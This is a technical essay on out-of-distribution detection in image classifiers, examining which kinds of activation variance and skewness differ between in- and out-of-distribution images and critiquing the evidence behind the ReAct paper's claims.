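# Variance and skewness of hidden-unit activations on out-of-distribution inputs

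## Classifiers, unfamiliar inputs and confidence scores

An image classifier assigns every image it receives to one class from a fixed list. A network trained to distinguish a thousand kinds of object will pick one of the thousand even for a photograph of something else, and may give that class a high probability. Researchers call such a photograph out-of-distribution (OOD) because it comes from a different distribution than the training images. An image from the training distribution is in-distribution (ID). OOD detection is the task of telling the two apart.

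Some research on that problem examines the network's activations, the numbers its hidden units compute when it classifies an image. Sun, Guo and Li (2021) reported in *ReAct* that in the last hidden layer, average activations vary more from unit to unit for OOD images than for ID images and are positively skewed, with a few very high values. They argued that these high values inflate the classifier's confidence, and that clipping them makes OOD images easier to detect. Other researchers have measured weaker activations on OOD images. Whether this contradicts *ReAct* depends on the network, the images and, to a large extent, which kind of variance the researchers computed.

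### From an image to a class

Much of this literature uses ResNet-50, a 50-layer convolutional network. Its convolutional layers slide small filters across their input. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, the activation map of one channel, with high values where the input matches the filter's pattern. Between convolutions, the network applies batch normalisation, which rescales each channel using statistics stored during training. It also applies the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which turns negative numbers into zero and leaves the rest unchanged. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the last convolutional stage outputs 2,048 activation maps of 7 × 7 positions each.

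Global average pooling then replaces each map with its mean. Suppose a map has only four positions, with the values −3, 1, −1 and 7. ReLU turns them into 0, 1, 0 and 7, and pooling returns their average, 2. The pooled values of all channels form the penultimate layer, written h(x) for an image x. Each entry is the activation of one hidden unit. ResNet-50 has 2,048 of these units, and the ResNet-18 that Sun and colleagues trained on low-resolution images has 512.

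A map with the value 2 at all four positions would also have pooled to 2. The average does not distinguish a channel that responded strongly in one corner from one that responded mildly everywhere, so how much a channel varies over image positions cannot be computed from h(x). *DAVIS* (2026) starts from this loss of information and proposes a detection method that uses the maps before pooling.

The pooled activations of ResNet-50 cannot be negative, because they are averages of ReLU outputs, which are all zero or positive. They have no upper limit, which already leaves more room for a long tail on the right than on the left. Many newer networks can have negative activations. Guglielmo and Masana (2026), in *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection*, list ten high-accuracy ImageNet models, and only two of them, a RegNet and a ResNet, have penultimate activations that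 are all non-negative. The others, including ConvNeXt (a modernised convolutional design) and DeiT (a transformer), use smoother functions than ReLU that let some negative values through.

The final layer multiplies the activations h(x) by a matrix of weights W and adds a vector of constants b, which gives one raw score, or logit, per class: f(x) = Wh(x) + b. Suppose a network has three hidden units and three classes, cat, dog and truck, with h(x) = (2, 0, 1) and b = 0. If the weights for "cat" are (2, −1, 1), its logit is 2 × 2 − 1 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 5. Weights of (0.5, 3, 1) for "dog" give a logit of 2, and (0, 1, 1) for "truck" give 1. The classifier predicts "cat" because it has the highest logit. A large activation affects the logits only through the weights that multiply it, so the same high value can raise one logit and lower another.

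### Which inputs count as out-of-distribution

The phrase "a different distribution" could cover almost anything, from a blurred photograph to a page of text. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) define OOD formally in *OpenOOD v1.5*: a distribution is OOD relative to a reference distribution if, for any share short of 100%, some region of inputs and labels holds at least that share of its probability and a vanishingly small share of the reference distribution's. Their example is a car image compared with a dataset of animals. In practice, researchers take one dataset as ID and collect OOD images from other datasets whose classes do not appear in it.

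An OOD image in this sense belongs to none of the classifier's classes. This definition excludes much of what other literatures call distribution shift. As Zhang and colleagues point out, a blurry dog is still a dog, and a classifier should recognise it, just as it should recognise a sketch or cartoon of a dog. They call such images covariate-shifted ID and test them in a separate "full-spectrum" setting, where a detector must accept them and still reject unknown objects. Sun and colleagues also restrict their work to inputs on which the model should make no prediction. An ordinary ID image that the classifier gets wrong is not OOD either. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection*, treat detecting such errors as a separate task, misclassification detection.

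A detector usually computes a single number for each image and accepts the image as in-distribution (ID) if the number exceeds a threshold. "Post-hoc" methods compute that number from a trained classifier without retraining it, and nearly all the methods relevant to activation variance and skewness are post-hoc.

### Softmax confidence and the energy score

The most obvious number to use is the classifier's own confidence. The softmax function turns logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum. If the logits are 5 for cat, 2 for dog and 1 for truck, the exponentials are 148.4, 7.4 and 2.7, which sum to 158.5, so the probabilities are 93.6%, 4.7% and 1.7%. The largest probability, here 93.6%, is called the maximum softmax probability (MSP).

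Doubts about confidence scores predate the work on activations. In *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014) generated images with an evolutionary algorithm that kept the variants a network classified most confidently. After 200 generations, a small digit classifier gave a median confidence of 99.99% to patterns in which no person would see a digit. AlexNet, trained on the much larger ImageNet collection, was harder to fool. When the algorithm mutated pixels one by one, median confidence was only 21.59% after 20,000 generations, although images for 45 classes exceeded 99%. An encoding that favours regular patterns raised the median to 88.11%. Because these images came from a deliberate search, they show that a classifier can be confident about meaningless inputs but are little evidence of how often it would meet them. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified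 and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) tested inputs that had not been optimised and found that a digit classifier gave random Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91%. They also found that OOD inputs tend to score lower than correctly classified ID inputs, even where both scores are high. On that basis they proposed the maximum softmax probability as a detector, and it has served as the baseline since.

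Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed a replacement that uses the same logits. The energy score is log Σ exp(f_k), where f_k is the logit of class k. They define energy as the negative of this quantity, so ID images have low energy, but papers on detection flip the sign so that higher means more in-distribution. For the image above, the energy score is log 158.5 = 5.07.

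A second image has logits 3, 0 and −1, each two lower than before. Its top softmax probability is still 93.6%, because softmax depends only on the differences between logits. Its energy score drops by two, to 3.07, because it also depends on their overall level. The logarithm of the maximum softmax probability equals the largest logit minus the energy score. Liu and colleagues observe that both terms tend to be higher for ID images, so the subtraction cancels some of the difference a detector needs. In a real example they give, a CIFAR-10 classifier assigned a softmax confidence of 1.0 to an image from its own test set and 0.99 to a photographed digit, while the energy scores were 11.19 and 7.11.

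They also argue that the energy score tracks the probability density of the training data, so that a low score marks an unlikely input. This argument is weaker than it sounds, because the standard training loss depends only on softmax probabilities. Adding the same number to every logit of an image leaves those probabilities unchanged, so the loss does not by itself tie the energy score to a density. Training does push the correct logit up relative to the others, and that alone tends to raise the score on familiar images. The case for the energy score is mostly empirical. The score matters here because it responds to the level of the logits, and so to the size of the activations that produce them, and because most of the experiments with clipped or reshaped activations use it.

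### FPR95 and AUROC

Nearly every paper uses two measures of detection quality. One of them, FPR95, is the share of OOD images that a detector accepts when its threshold is set to accept 95% of ID images. With 200 ID images and 100 OOD images, for example, the threshold is set so that 190 of the ID images score above it. If 30 of the OOD images also score above it, FPR95 is 30%. Lower is better, and a detector that assigns scores at random gets 95%.

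AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen ID image scores higher than a randomly chosen OOD image. It needs no threshold, and chance is 50%. If the ID scores are 9, 7 and 4 and the OOD scores are 6 and 3, the ID image scores higher in five of the six pairs (all but 4 and 6), so the AUROC is 83%. Because only the order of the scores matters, a classifier can be overconfident on OOD images and still separate them well from ID images. The digit classifier that gave Gaussian noise an average confidence of 91% still separated that noise from real digits with an AUROC of 90%, according to Hendrycks and Gimpel.

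The measures can disagree because FPR95 depends on where the lowest-scoring ID images fall, while AUROC depends on how all the images are ranked. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on texture images, switching from softmax to energy scores improved FPR95 from 59.28% to 52.79% but worsened AUROC from 88.50% to 85.22%. Reporting only one of the two measures may hide such a disagreement.

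Papers also differ in how they define FPR95. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, and Sun and colleagues treat ID images as the positive class, as in the definition above. Zhang and colleagues treat OOD images as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of ID images wrongly rejected when the detector catches 95% of OOD images. The two versions are not directly comparable, but AUROC is the same under either convention.

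### The test sets

Most of the evidence comes from a handful of pairings. For classifiers trained on ImageNet-1K, a collection of about 1.2 million training photographs in 1,000 classes, the usual OOD sets go back to Huang and Li (2021), in *MOS*, who selected classes by hand to avoid overlap with ImageNet:

- iNaturalist: 10,000 photographs from 110 classes of plants.
- SUN: 10,000 pictures of 50 kinds of mostly natural scene, such as forests and icebergs.
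- Places: another 10,000 scene pictures, from 50 categories of a different database.
- Textures: 5,640 images of surface patterns.

After overlapping class names are removed, a picture may still contain an ImageNet object, especially if it shows a scene, which can include many objects.

CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 are collections of 32 × 32 pixel images in 10 and 100 classes. Researchers usually test classifiers trained on them against SVHN (photographed house-number digits), Textures, Places365, LSUN (10,000 pictures of ten kinds of scene, in cropped and shrunken versions) and iSUN (8,925 shrunken scene pictures). Zhang and colleagues leave out the shrunken LSUN images because they contain obvious artifacts that make detection trivial. A good result on that set may therefore reflect the resizing more than the content.

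The same method can also perform quite differently on small and large benchmarks. Huang and Li trained one architecture on ImageNet subsets with increasing numbers of classes and scored inputs by maximum softmax probability. FPR95 rose from 17.34% with 50 classes to 76.94% with 1,000, while a random score would give 95%.

OpenOOD, the benchmark that Zhang and colleagues maintain, divides its OOD sets into near-OOD and far-OOD. For CIFAR-10, the near sets are CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, which also show specific objects. The far sets are MNIST (handwritten digits), SVHN, Textures and Places365. The CIFAR-100 benchmark uses the same sets, except that CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100. For ImageNet-1K and a 200-class subset of it, the far sets are iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O, which is drawn from Open Images. The near sets are SSB-hard, with 49,000 images from 980 other categories of the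 larger ImageNet-21K, and NINCO, with 5,879 images in 64 classes. *Beyond Perceptual Distance* (2024) describes NINCO as manually checked to contain no object from any ImageNet-1K class, which addresses the overlap problem of the older sets.

Zhang and colleagues divided the out-of-distribution sets for CIFAR into "near" and "far" by how much their content differs from CIFAR's. They found this too ambiguous for ImageNet, which has a thousand varied classes, so they grouped those sets by how difficult they were for existing detectors. The near sets are therefore harder on ImageNet partly by construction. With ResNet-50, softmax confidence reaches an AUROC of 76.02% on the near group and 85.23% on the far group. On CIFAR-100, where the grouping is based on content, it reaches 80.27% on the near group and 77.76% on the far group, so images with more distant content are not always easier to detect.

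The energy score's advantage varies just as much. On the same ImageNet benchmark, it raises far-OOD AUROC to 89.47% but leaves near-OOD AUROC almost unchanged at 75.89%. The advantage also varies with architecture. Guglielmo and Masana report that the energy score's AUROC on ImageNet is 84.03% with ResNet-50, 72.35% with a vision transformer (ViT-B/16) and 59.36% with ConvNeXt-B. Random guessing would give 50%.

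## Which variance and which skewness

A classifier's penultimate-layer activations on a set of images form a table with one row per image and one column per hidden unit. Researchers have used "variance" for at least four quantities: the variation of the column averages across units, the variation within a column across images, the variation within a row across units, and the variation inside a channel's activation map before pooling. OOD images can have higher variance by one of these measures but not by another.

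### Four kinds of spread

Let h_i(x) be the activation of unit i on image x, for d units and N images. The unit mean μ_i is the average of h_i(x) over the N images, and μ̄ is the average of the d unit means. For a single image, h̄(x) is the average activation over its d units. Before pooling, a_ip(x) is the value of channel i at position p, out of P positions. The four spreads, written as variances, are:

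| Quantity | Formula | What it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Across-unit spread | A = (1/d) Σ_i (μ_i − μ̄)² | a dataset |
| Within-unit spread | τ_i² = (1/N) Σ_x (h_i(x) − μ_i)² | one unit on a dataset |
| Single-input spread | S(x) = (1/d) Σ_i (h_i(x) − h̄(x))² | one image |
| Spatial spread | s_i²(x) = (1/P) Σ_p (a_ip(x) − h_i(x))² | one channel on one image |

The square root of each gives the corresponding standard deviation.

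Sun and colleagues' claim about OOD images concerns across-unit spread. They plot the unit means as a line, with a shaded band showing each unit's standard deviation over images, which is within-unit spread. They describe ID activations as having a near-constant mean and standard deviation, meaning that neither changes much from one unit to the next. A wide band would still fit that description if its width were about the same for every unit.

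The mathematical model initially separates variation between units from variation within each unit across images. It draws a centre for each unit, then lets the unit's activation vary around that centre with variance τ². It then averages over units, so a single parameter, σ_out, has to cover both sources of variation. Before ReLU, the combined variance is the variance of the centres plus τ². σ_out could therefore be larger because units differ more from each other or because their activations vary more from image to image.

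Spatial spread is a separate quantity because pooling discards it. The earlier maps of 0, 1, 0, 7 and of 2 everywhere pool to the same value, but their spatial variances are 8.5 and 0. *DAVIS* takes each channel's spatial standard deviation and maximum from the maps.

### A worked example

The numbers below are invented. Three ID images and three OOD images pass through a network with four hidden units.

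| Image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Unit 4 | Average over units | Single-input spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ID 1 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| ID 2 | 0 | 6 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| ID 3 | 0 | 0 | 6 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| **ID unit means** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | | |
| OOD 1 | 5 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3.5 |
| OOD 2 | 5 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3.5 |
| OOD 3 | 5 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3.5 |
| **OOD unit means** | 5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | | |

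The ID unit means are all equal, so their across-unit spread is 0. The OOD unit means are 5, 1, 1 and 1, which gives an across-unit spread of (9 + 1 + 1 + 1)/4 = 3, so OOD images vary more by this measure. But each ID image has more uneven activations than any OOD image, with a single-input spread of 6 against 3.5. Different ID images strongly activate different units, so the peaks disappear when the columns are averaged, whereas the OOD images all strongly activate unit 1, so its mean stays high.

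The variance of all twelve numbers in a group equals the across-unit spread plus the average within-unit spread. It also equals the average single-input spread plus the variance of the images' averages, which is zero here. The total variance is 6 for the ID images (0 + 6 = 6 + 0) and 3.5 for the OOD images (3 + 0.5 = 3.5 + 0).

Two research groups could therefore study the same network, report opposite results about "variance" and both be right. The identity limits how this can happen, in a way that anyone with the activations can check. If across-unit spread is larger for OOD images and single-input spread is larger for ID images, then units must vary more from image to image on ID data, unless the images' overall averages vary much more among the OOD images.

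Guglielmo and Masana sort each image's activations by size and then average over images at each rank. In the example, this ranked activation profile is 6, 2, 0, 0 for ID images and 5, 2, 1, 0 for OOD images, so the ID profile has the higher peak. A plot of the unit means, by contrast, would show a peak only for the OOD images. Across-unit spread depends on which unit produced which value, and sorting discards that information.

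Guglielmo and Masana also examine the share of an image's total activation that comes from its largest activations. The largest activation makes up 6/8, or 75%, of the total in each ID image and 62.5% in each OOD image. Like single-input spread, this share can be computed from one image.

### Three measures of skewness

A distribution with positive skew has a longer or heavier tail on the right than on the left. The usual measure of skewness is the third standardised moment, which for n numbers v_j with mean v̄ and standard deviation s is (1/n) Σ_j ((v_j − v̄)/s)³. Cubing keeps the sign of each deviation and gives far more weight to large ones.

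In the example, the OOD unit means are 5, 1, 1 and 1, which have a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 1.73. Their deviations from the mean are 3, −1, −1 and −1, and the cubes of these deviations average (27 − 3)/4 = 6. Dividing 6 by the cubed standard deviation, 5.20, gives a skewness of 1.15.

Pearson's mode skewness is a simpler measure, defined as the mean minus the mode (the most common value), divided by the standard deviation. For the same four numbers it is (2 − 1)/1.73 = 0.58. Both measures are positive here, but their signs can differ. The list 0, 1, 2, 2, 4 has a third standardised moment of 0.37 and a mode skewness of −0.15, because the 4 contributes most to the sum of cubed deviations, while the mean of 1.8 is just below the mode of 2. Mode skewness is also awkward to compute for real activations because few of them repeat exactly, so the mode depends on how one smooths the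 histogram.

Sun and colleagues use Pearson's coefficient for one step of their theory, the claim that adding symmetric noise to positively skewed centres gives a positively skewed result. They say this can be shown rigorously if the distribution of the centres has a single peak. If skewness is measured by the third moment, the step doesn't need this condition, because independent symmetric noise leaves the third central moment unchanged. More noise brings the standardised value closer to zero but doesn't change its sign. Their empirical evidence for the skew comes from histograms of unit means, where they compare the tails on either side of the median.

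Their theory then describes skewness by a parameter, ε, of the epsilon-skew-normal distribution, which Mudholkar and Hutson introduced in 2000. This distribution joins two halves of normal curves at the mode μ. With φ for the standard normal density, its density is:

- φ((x − μ)/(σ(1 + ε)))/σ for x below μ
- φ((x − μ)/(σ(1 − ε)))/σ for x at or above μ

The sign convention is easy to misread, because a negative ε means positive skew. With ε = −0.4, the side left of the mode has a width of 0.6σ and holds 30% of the probability, while the right side has a width of 1.4σ and holds 70%. With ε = 0, the distribution is normal. With ε = −1, it is a positive half-normal distribution with no probability below the mode, as *Birnbaum-Saunders Distribution* (2018) notes.

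*On the Robustness and Asymptotic Properties for Maximum Likelihood Estimators of Parameters* (2017) gives a general formula for the moments, which can be used to convert ε into the other two measures. By this formula, the mean is μ − 4εσ/√(2π) and the variance is σ²(1 + 3ε² − 8ε²/π). For ε = −0.4, the third standardised moment is 0.58 and the mode skewness is 0.62.

By the same formula, the third standardised moment of an epsilon-skew-normal distribution is at most about 0.995, reached at ε = −1. The four OOD unit means above have a skewness of 1.15, which is too high for any member of this family. If a few units have extreme averages, a fitted epsilon-skew-normal curve will understate them.

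Researchers have also used ε for different distributions. Sun and colleagues apply it to activations pooled over units with different centres. *Exploiting Discrepancy in Feature Statistic for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Guan, Chen and colleagues, 2024) applies it to one unit at a time, using the unit's pre-ReLU values across images. A unit's values can be strongly skewed across images even when the unit means have no skew, as with units 1 to 3 on the ID images in the example.

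### Skewed compared with what

Positive skew is common on familiar images too. Guan and colleagues plot the pre-ReLU activations of a randomly chosen unit in an ImageNet ResNet-50 and find a longer right tail on both ImageNet and the plant photographs of iNaturalist. *TSRE* (Gao, He and colleagues, 2025) also reports that activations on the training data are often clearly skewed, whereas earlier methods assumed a normal distribution.

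ReLU adds to this. Values that follow a normal distribution centred on zero have a skewness of 0, which rises to 1.64 after ReLU sets the negative half to zero. Pooling over many positions usually reduces the skew without removing it. Right skew is still only a tendency (the values 0, 5, 5, 5 are skewed to the left), and it is weaker in networks whose penultimate activations can be negative.

Positive skewness in OOD activations is therefore hard to interpret without measuring ID activations in the same way. In the invented table, the four activations of each OOD image have a skewness of 0.69, but those of each ID image are even more skewed, at 0.82.

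Comparing skewness alone is not enough either, because the formula divides by the standard deviation and so removes the size of the spread. The unit means 2.03, 1.99, 1.99 and 1.99 have the same skewness as 5, 1, 1 and 1, even though the first four are nearly equal and none is unusually high. A few units can stand far above the rest, as Sun and colleagues describe, only if the unit means are both skewed and widely spread.

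### From a dataset to a single image

A detector has to classify one image at a time, and unit means can't be estimated from one image. An image gives a single activation per unit, which doesn't show whether the unit would respond as strongly to other images from the same source. Averaging over one image returns that image's own activations, so across-unit spread becomes single-input spread.

In the example, this reverses the result. Someone who knew that OOD data have the larger across-unit spread, and so rejected images with a large variance over units, would reject all three ID images and accept all three OOD images.

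With several images from the same source, the signature gradually appears. Suppose one draws n images independently and averages their activations unit by unit. The expected across-unit spread of those averages is A + (S̄ − A)/n, where A is the across-unit spread of the whole source and S̄ is its average single-input spread. For the table, this gives:

| Images averaged | ID | OOD |
|---|---|---|
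| 1 | 6 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 3.25 |
| 10 | 0.6 | 3.05 |

Two images are enough to reverse the order here, but only on average and only because the numbers are so extreme. By the same formula, we can learn about A from the signature of a dataset with thousands of images, but almost nothing about S̄. A user who receives mixed images one at a time has no such batch to average.

A detector therefore needs either a statistic of the single image or reference values fixed in advance from ID data. Clipping uses a reference value. It compares each activation with a threshold chosen from ID activations, so it needs no unit means for the new image.

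### Detectors built on activation moments

The simplest statistic of a single image is its average activation over units, h̄(x). Guan and colleagues found that this average tends to be higher for ID images, and multiplied the energy score by 1 + h̄(x). They also tested the average alone on an ImageNet ResNet-50, with iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures as OOD sets. It reached an average AUROC of 87.08% and an FPR95 of 44.68%, compared with 86.17% and 58.41% for the energy score. The average did at least as well as the energy score, which is computed from the logits, even though it ignores the final layer's weights and the classes.

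When they added this factor to an energy score computed after clipping, FPR95 fell from 31.43% to 19.17%. The benefit was less clear on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18, where AUROC rose from 92.26% to 93.22% but FPR95 worsened from 31.65% to 33.20%. The average also does not measure spread. In the invented table it is 2 for every image, so it could not separate the two groups even though their single-input spreads differ.

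Hassan, Ngo and colleagues (2026), in *Catalyst*, extend the idea to statistics from before pooling. For each channel they take the mean, the spatial standard deviation or the maximum, cap it at a threshold, and add up the results over all channels. They then multiply the energy score by this sum. FPR95 changed as follows:

| Score | ImageNet, ResNet-50 | CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 |
|---|---|---|
| Energy alone | 57.48% | 35.50% |
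| × sum of channel means | 28.42% | 24.85% |
| × sum of spatial standard deviations | 29.75% | 17.72% |
| × sum of channel maxima | 29.89% | 16.59% |

Spatial spread does not explain all of this. Doubling every value in an activation map doubles its mean, standard deviation and maximum, so all three sums partly measure how strongly the network responds overall. On ImageNet the plain mean does slightly better than the other two, which suggests that the overall response accounts for most of the gain there. On CIFAR-10 the spatial statistics seem to add something. Hassan and colleagues found that combining several statistics did not significantly improve on the best single one. For the harder task of telling CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100, they report only marginal gains over SCALE, an earlier method that rescales activations.

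Other methods use moments of the training data to decide which activations are normal. BATS, from *Boosting Out-of-distribution Detection with Typical Features* (2022), clips each channel's activations to within a fixed number of standard deviations of the channel's training mean. The standard deviation is the within-unit spread on ID data. *Exploring Channel-Aware Typical Features for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (He, Yuan and colleagues, 2024) argues that the same number of standard deviations does not suit every channel. Its method, LAPS, adjusts each channel's limits according to how the channel's mean and standard deviation compare with the averages over all channels. The LAPS formula does not use skewness.

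Gao and colleagues do add skewness. They average each channel's activations over the training images of each class, compute the third standardised moment of these class averages, and subtract it from both limits, so a positively skewed channel gets a lower range. Oddly, this subtracts a number without units from limits that are activation values. A skewness of 1 lowers the range by two standard deviations in a channel whose standard deviation is 0.5, but by half a standard deviation where it is 2. For comparison, 90% of the ID activations in the ResNet-50 that Sun and colleagues tested lie below 1.00.

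All three methods fix the moments before the test image arrives and still end with the energy score. The skewness that Gao and colleagues compute describes how a channel responds to the training classes. It is not the skewness of the unit means on OOD data or of a single image's activations.

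## The original observation on ImageNet

Sun and colleagues took a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet and compared its penultimate-layer activations on ImageNet photographs with those on plant photographs from iNaturalist. For each unit, they computed the mean and standard deviation over each set of images.

In their main plot, Sun and colleagues show the mean activation of each unit side by side, with a band for the spread within each unit. On ImageNet, the line of means is nearly flat and the band has nearly the same width everywhere. On the OOD images from iNaturalist, the means vary widely from unit to unit, and the largest deviations are sharp upward peaks. They call such activations "chaotic", by which they mean this larger variance across units.

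A plot like this squeezes up to 2,048 units into a few centimetres, so a reader can see that some units stand out, but not how many, or whether the rest differ much between the two datasets.

Individual ImageNet photographs produce some high activations even though the ImageNet line is flat. Sun and colleagues computed percentiles of the ID activations to choose a clipping threshold, and found that 65% of the activations lie below 0.50, 90% below 1.00, 95% below 1.50 and 99% below 2.25. An average ImageNet photograph therefore has about 200 units above 1.00 and about 20 above 2.25. The line can be flat only because different photographs activate different units, like the ID images in the invented table. On iNaturalist, by contrast, certain units have high averages over the whole dataset.

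### Four histograms

To show that the pattern holds beyond iNaturalist, Sun and colleagues drew histograms of the unit means for iNaturalist, SUN, Places and Textures. In all four, the right tail is heavier than the left. Half the units always lie on each side of the median, so a heavier right tail means that the values on the right extend further out. The horizontal axes are marked at 0, 1 and 2, so the scale reaches well above 1.00, the level that only a tenth of individual ID activations exceed.

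The paper does not include the same histogram for ImageNet, so the comparison with ID data depends on the flat line in the main plot. That line shows the spread of the unit means more clearly than their skew, because means that barely differ can still be strongly skewed.

The skew may also be partly a by-product of the spread, so I would not count the two as independent findings. Unit means in this network cannot fall below zero, and the average ID activation is somewhere near 0.5, judging by the percentiles above. If the unit means spread widely from there, they will tend to have a long right tail. For non-negative numbers, the third standardised moment must be positive when the standard deviation exceeds the mean.

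Sun and colleagues give no skewness coefficient and no statistical test. The lack of a test matters little, because a unit whose activation has a standard deviation of 1 across images has a mean accurate to about 0.01 over 10,000 images, so sampling error cannot explain visible peaks. The lack of a coefficient is a bigger problem, because readers cannot tell from the paper how much more skewed the OOD means are than the ID means, or rank the four datasets by skewness.

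### Plants, fields and water

The four datasets are less varied than their names suggest. According to *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild* (2021), the full iNaturalist dataset has 859,000 photographs of more than 5,000 species of plants and animals, but the test set has no animals. Sun and colleagues print the test set's full species list, which includes poison oak, avocado, several cacti and ferns, and one seaweed.

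Huang and Li chose 50 "nature-related concepts" from the SUN database's 397 categories of indoor and outdoor scenes. A few, such as catacombs and urban canals, are not really nature, but almost all are vegetation, water, ice or bare land, such as bamboo forest and badlands. The Places list is nearly the same. Of its 50 categories, 38 also appear by name in the SUN selection, and a 39th, waterfall, appears there as three kinds. Agreement between the SUN and Places histograms is therefore weak evidence that the pattern generalises. Of the four sets, only Textures shows something other than plants and landscapes.

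The selection did not entirely keep ImageNet's classes out. Bitterwolf, Müller and Hein (*In or Out?*, 2023) examined samples of 400 images from several test sets. Leaving out unclear cases, they found ImageNet content in 59.5% of the Places images and 25.6% of the Textures images. Some of the overlap is visible in the category names. ImageNet has classes for hay, corn, seashore and lakeshore, while Places has hayfield, cornfield and lagoon. The SUN selection also includes hayfield and cornfield. Researchers still use the same subsets. *Mysteries of the Deep* (2025) uses all four and describes the Textures images as disjoint from the object categories of its ID datasets, which is hard to reconcile with the 2023 findings.

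If the familiar objects in the OOD sets are spread evenly over ImageNet's classes, they probably make the two groups look more alike, so the true difference would be larger than the plots suggest. The effect is less clear if the objects come largely from a few classes, such as hay and lakeshores, because images of those classes would repeatedly activate the same units.

### Unfamiliar content or narrow content

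I think the main weakness of the comparison is that the two datasets differ in subject matter. ImageNet photographs cover a thousand classes, from dogs to trucks, while the iNaturalist test set covers plants. Suppose a unit has an average activation of 1.5 on pictures that contain foliage and 0.2 on all others. If 5% of ImageNet photographs and 90% of iNaturalist photographs contain foliage, the unit's mean activation is 0.27 on ImageNet and 1.37 on iNaturalist. This invented example shows how a sharp peak can arise even though the unit responds to foliage in the same way in both datasets and no single OOD picture produces an abnormal activation.

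Some of the across-unit spread on iNaturalist could therefore come from the narrowness of the dataset, whether or not its content is unfamiliar. Plotting the unit means for a narrow part of ImageNet, such as one dog breed or a few related classes, would be a simple control, but Sun and colleagues did not include one. If the line for that subset also had sharp peaks, the flat line for all of ImageNet would be the wrong baseline.

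Textures helps a little here because its images show 47 kinds of pattern and share little foliage. But they are still close-ups of surfaces, and the paper gives only a histogram for Textures, with no ImageNet curve beside it.

### Random noise

Sun and colleagues also plotted the unit activations for images of Gaussian noise, whose pixels they drew independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. They used these images as a validation set for choosing the clipping threshold, so they needed to check that the network responded to them as it did to real OOD photographs. They reported that, as with the photographs, the unit means were skewed and widely spread, and some units had very high activations.

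Noise contains neither plants nor scenery, so the pattern cannot be a peculiarity of natural landscapes. But noise is a poor test of the narrowness explanation, because all pictures of noise look alike to a person, and very likely to the network, which makes the dataset extremely narrow. If every picture produces roughly the same activations, averaging over thousands of them smooths out almost nothing, and the unit means look like the activations of one picture. On ImageNet, averaging removes nearly all the peaks. The plot for noise would then compare something close to a single input with the average of a very diverse dataset.

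### Earlier layers

The pattern depends on depth. Sun and colleagues plotted activations for ImageNet and iNaturalist at the output of each of ResNet-50's four successive groups of convolutional layers, which they call residual blocks. The activations for the two datasets look much more alike in the first three groups than in the last, where the pattern is distinct.

They attribute this to early layers detecting simple features that both kinds of picture share. They give the example of Gabor filters, which respond to edges or stripes of a particular orientation. A photograph of a cactus has edges just as a photograph of a dog does, so the units that detect edges have similar averages on both. Units that respond to more meaningful content appear only deeper in the network, and their averages differ between the datasets.

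This is plausible, and it fits what researchers generally find in convolutional networks. Sun and colleagues offer it as an interpretation and did not test it separately. They also report that clipping the output of any of the first three groups made detection worse than not clipping. I am not sure how much this supports the interpretation, since altering an early layer also disturbs every later computation on ID images.

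The layer comparison also doesn't rule out narrow content as the cause, because the peaks would appear late under either explanation. Units that respond to leaves or water should be more common deep in the network, and a dataset full of leaves would give those units high average activations even if leaves were common in the training data.

### How far the plots support the general claim

Sun and colleagues describe the positive skew as "surprisingly consistent across datasets and model architectures". Their plots cover the following cases, all with networks trained on ImageNet:

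| Network | Images | What they plotted |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist, ImageNet | unit means and within-unit spread |
| ResNet-50 | iNaturalist, SUN, Places, Textures | histograms of unit means, none for ImageNet |
| ResNet-50, four depths | iNaturalist, ImageNet | unit activations at each depth |
| ResNet-50 | Gaussian noise, ImageNet | unit activations |
| Network with weight normalisation | iNaturalist, ImageNet | unit activations |

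A further plot, which tests an explanation based on batch normalisation, uses iNaturalist again.

The claim has some support across datasets, from four sets of photographs and one of noise, though two of the sets are nearly the same. It has very little support across architectures. The network in the last row uses weight normalisation, which rescales the weights and needs no stored activation statistics, so the pattern does not require batch normalisation. Sun and colleagues report the same pattern in a network with group normalisation, another alternative to batch normalisation, but do not plot it. They also tested clipping on MobileNet-v2, a lightweight network for phones, and on CIFAR classifiers, again without plotting activations. Clipping improved detection, which suggests that high activations were a problem in those networks too, but these tests did not measure unit means.

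Sun's thesis, *Detecting and Learning Out-of-Distribution Data in the Open world* (2023), republishes the same histograms and theoretical model, so it should not count as a replication.

### Later measurements on ImageNet

Two papers from 2026 measured related statistics with a ResNet-50 on ImageNet. *DAVIS* is closer to the original because it also averages each unit over a whole dataset. It compares ImageNet with Textures and finds that most units have a higher mean on ImageNet. The network was probably very similar to the one Sun and colleagues used, since plain energy scores give an FPR95 on Textures of 52.43% in *DAVIS* and 53.72% in *ReAct*.

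This result and abnormally high OOD activations can both hold. Suppose ten units each average 0.45 on ID images. If nine of them average 0.3 on OOD images and the tenth averages 1.8, the overall average is still 0.45. Nine of the ten units are higher on ID data, but the OOD means are widely spread and strongly skewed to the right. If a few units are far more active than the rest on OOD images, one would expect most units to be lower on OOD than on ID images. This pattern also fits the finding by Guan and colleagues that the average over all units tends to be higher for ID images.

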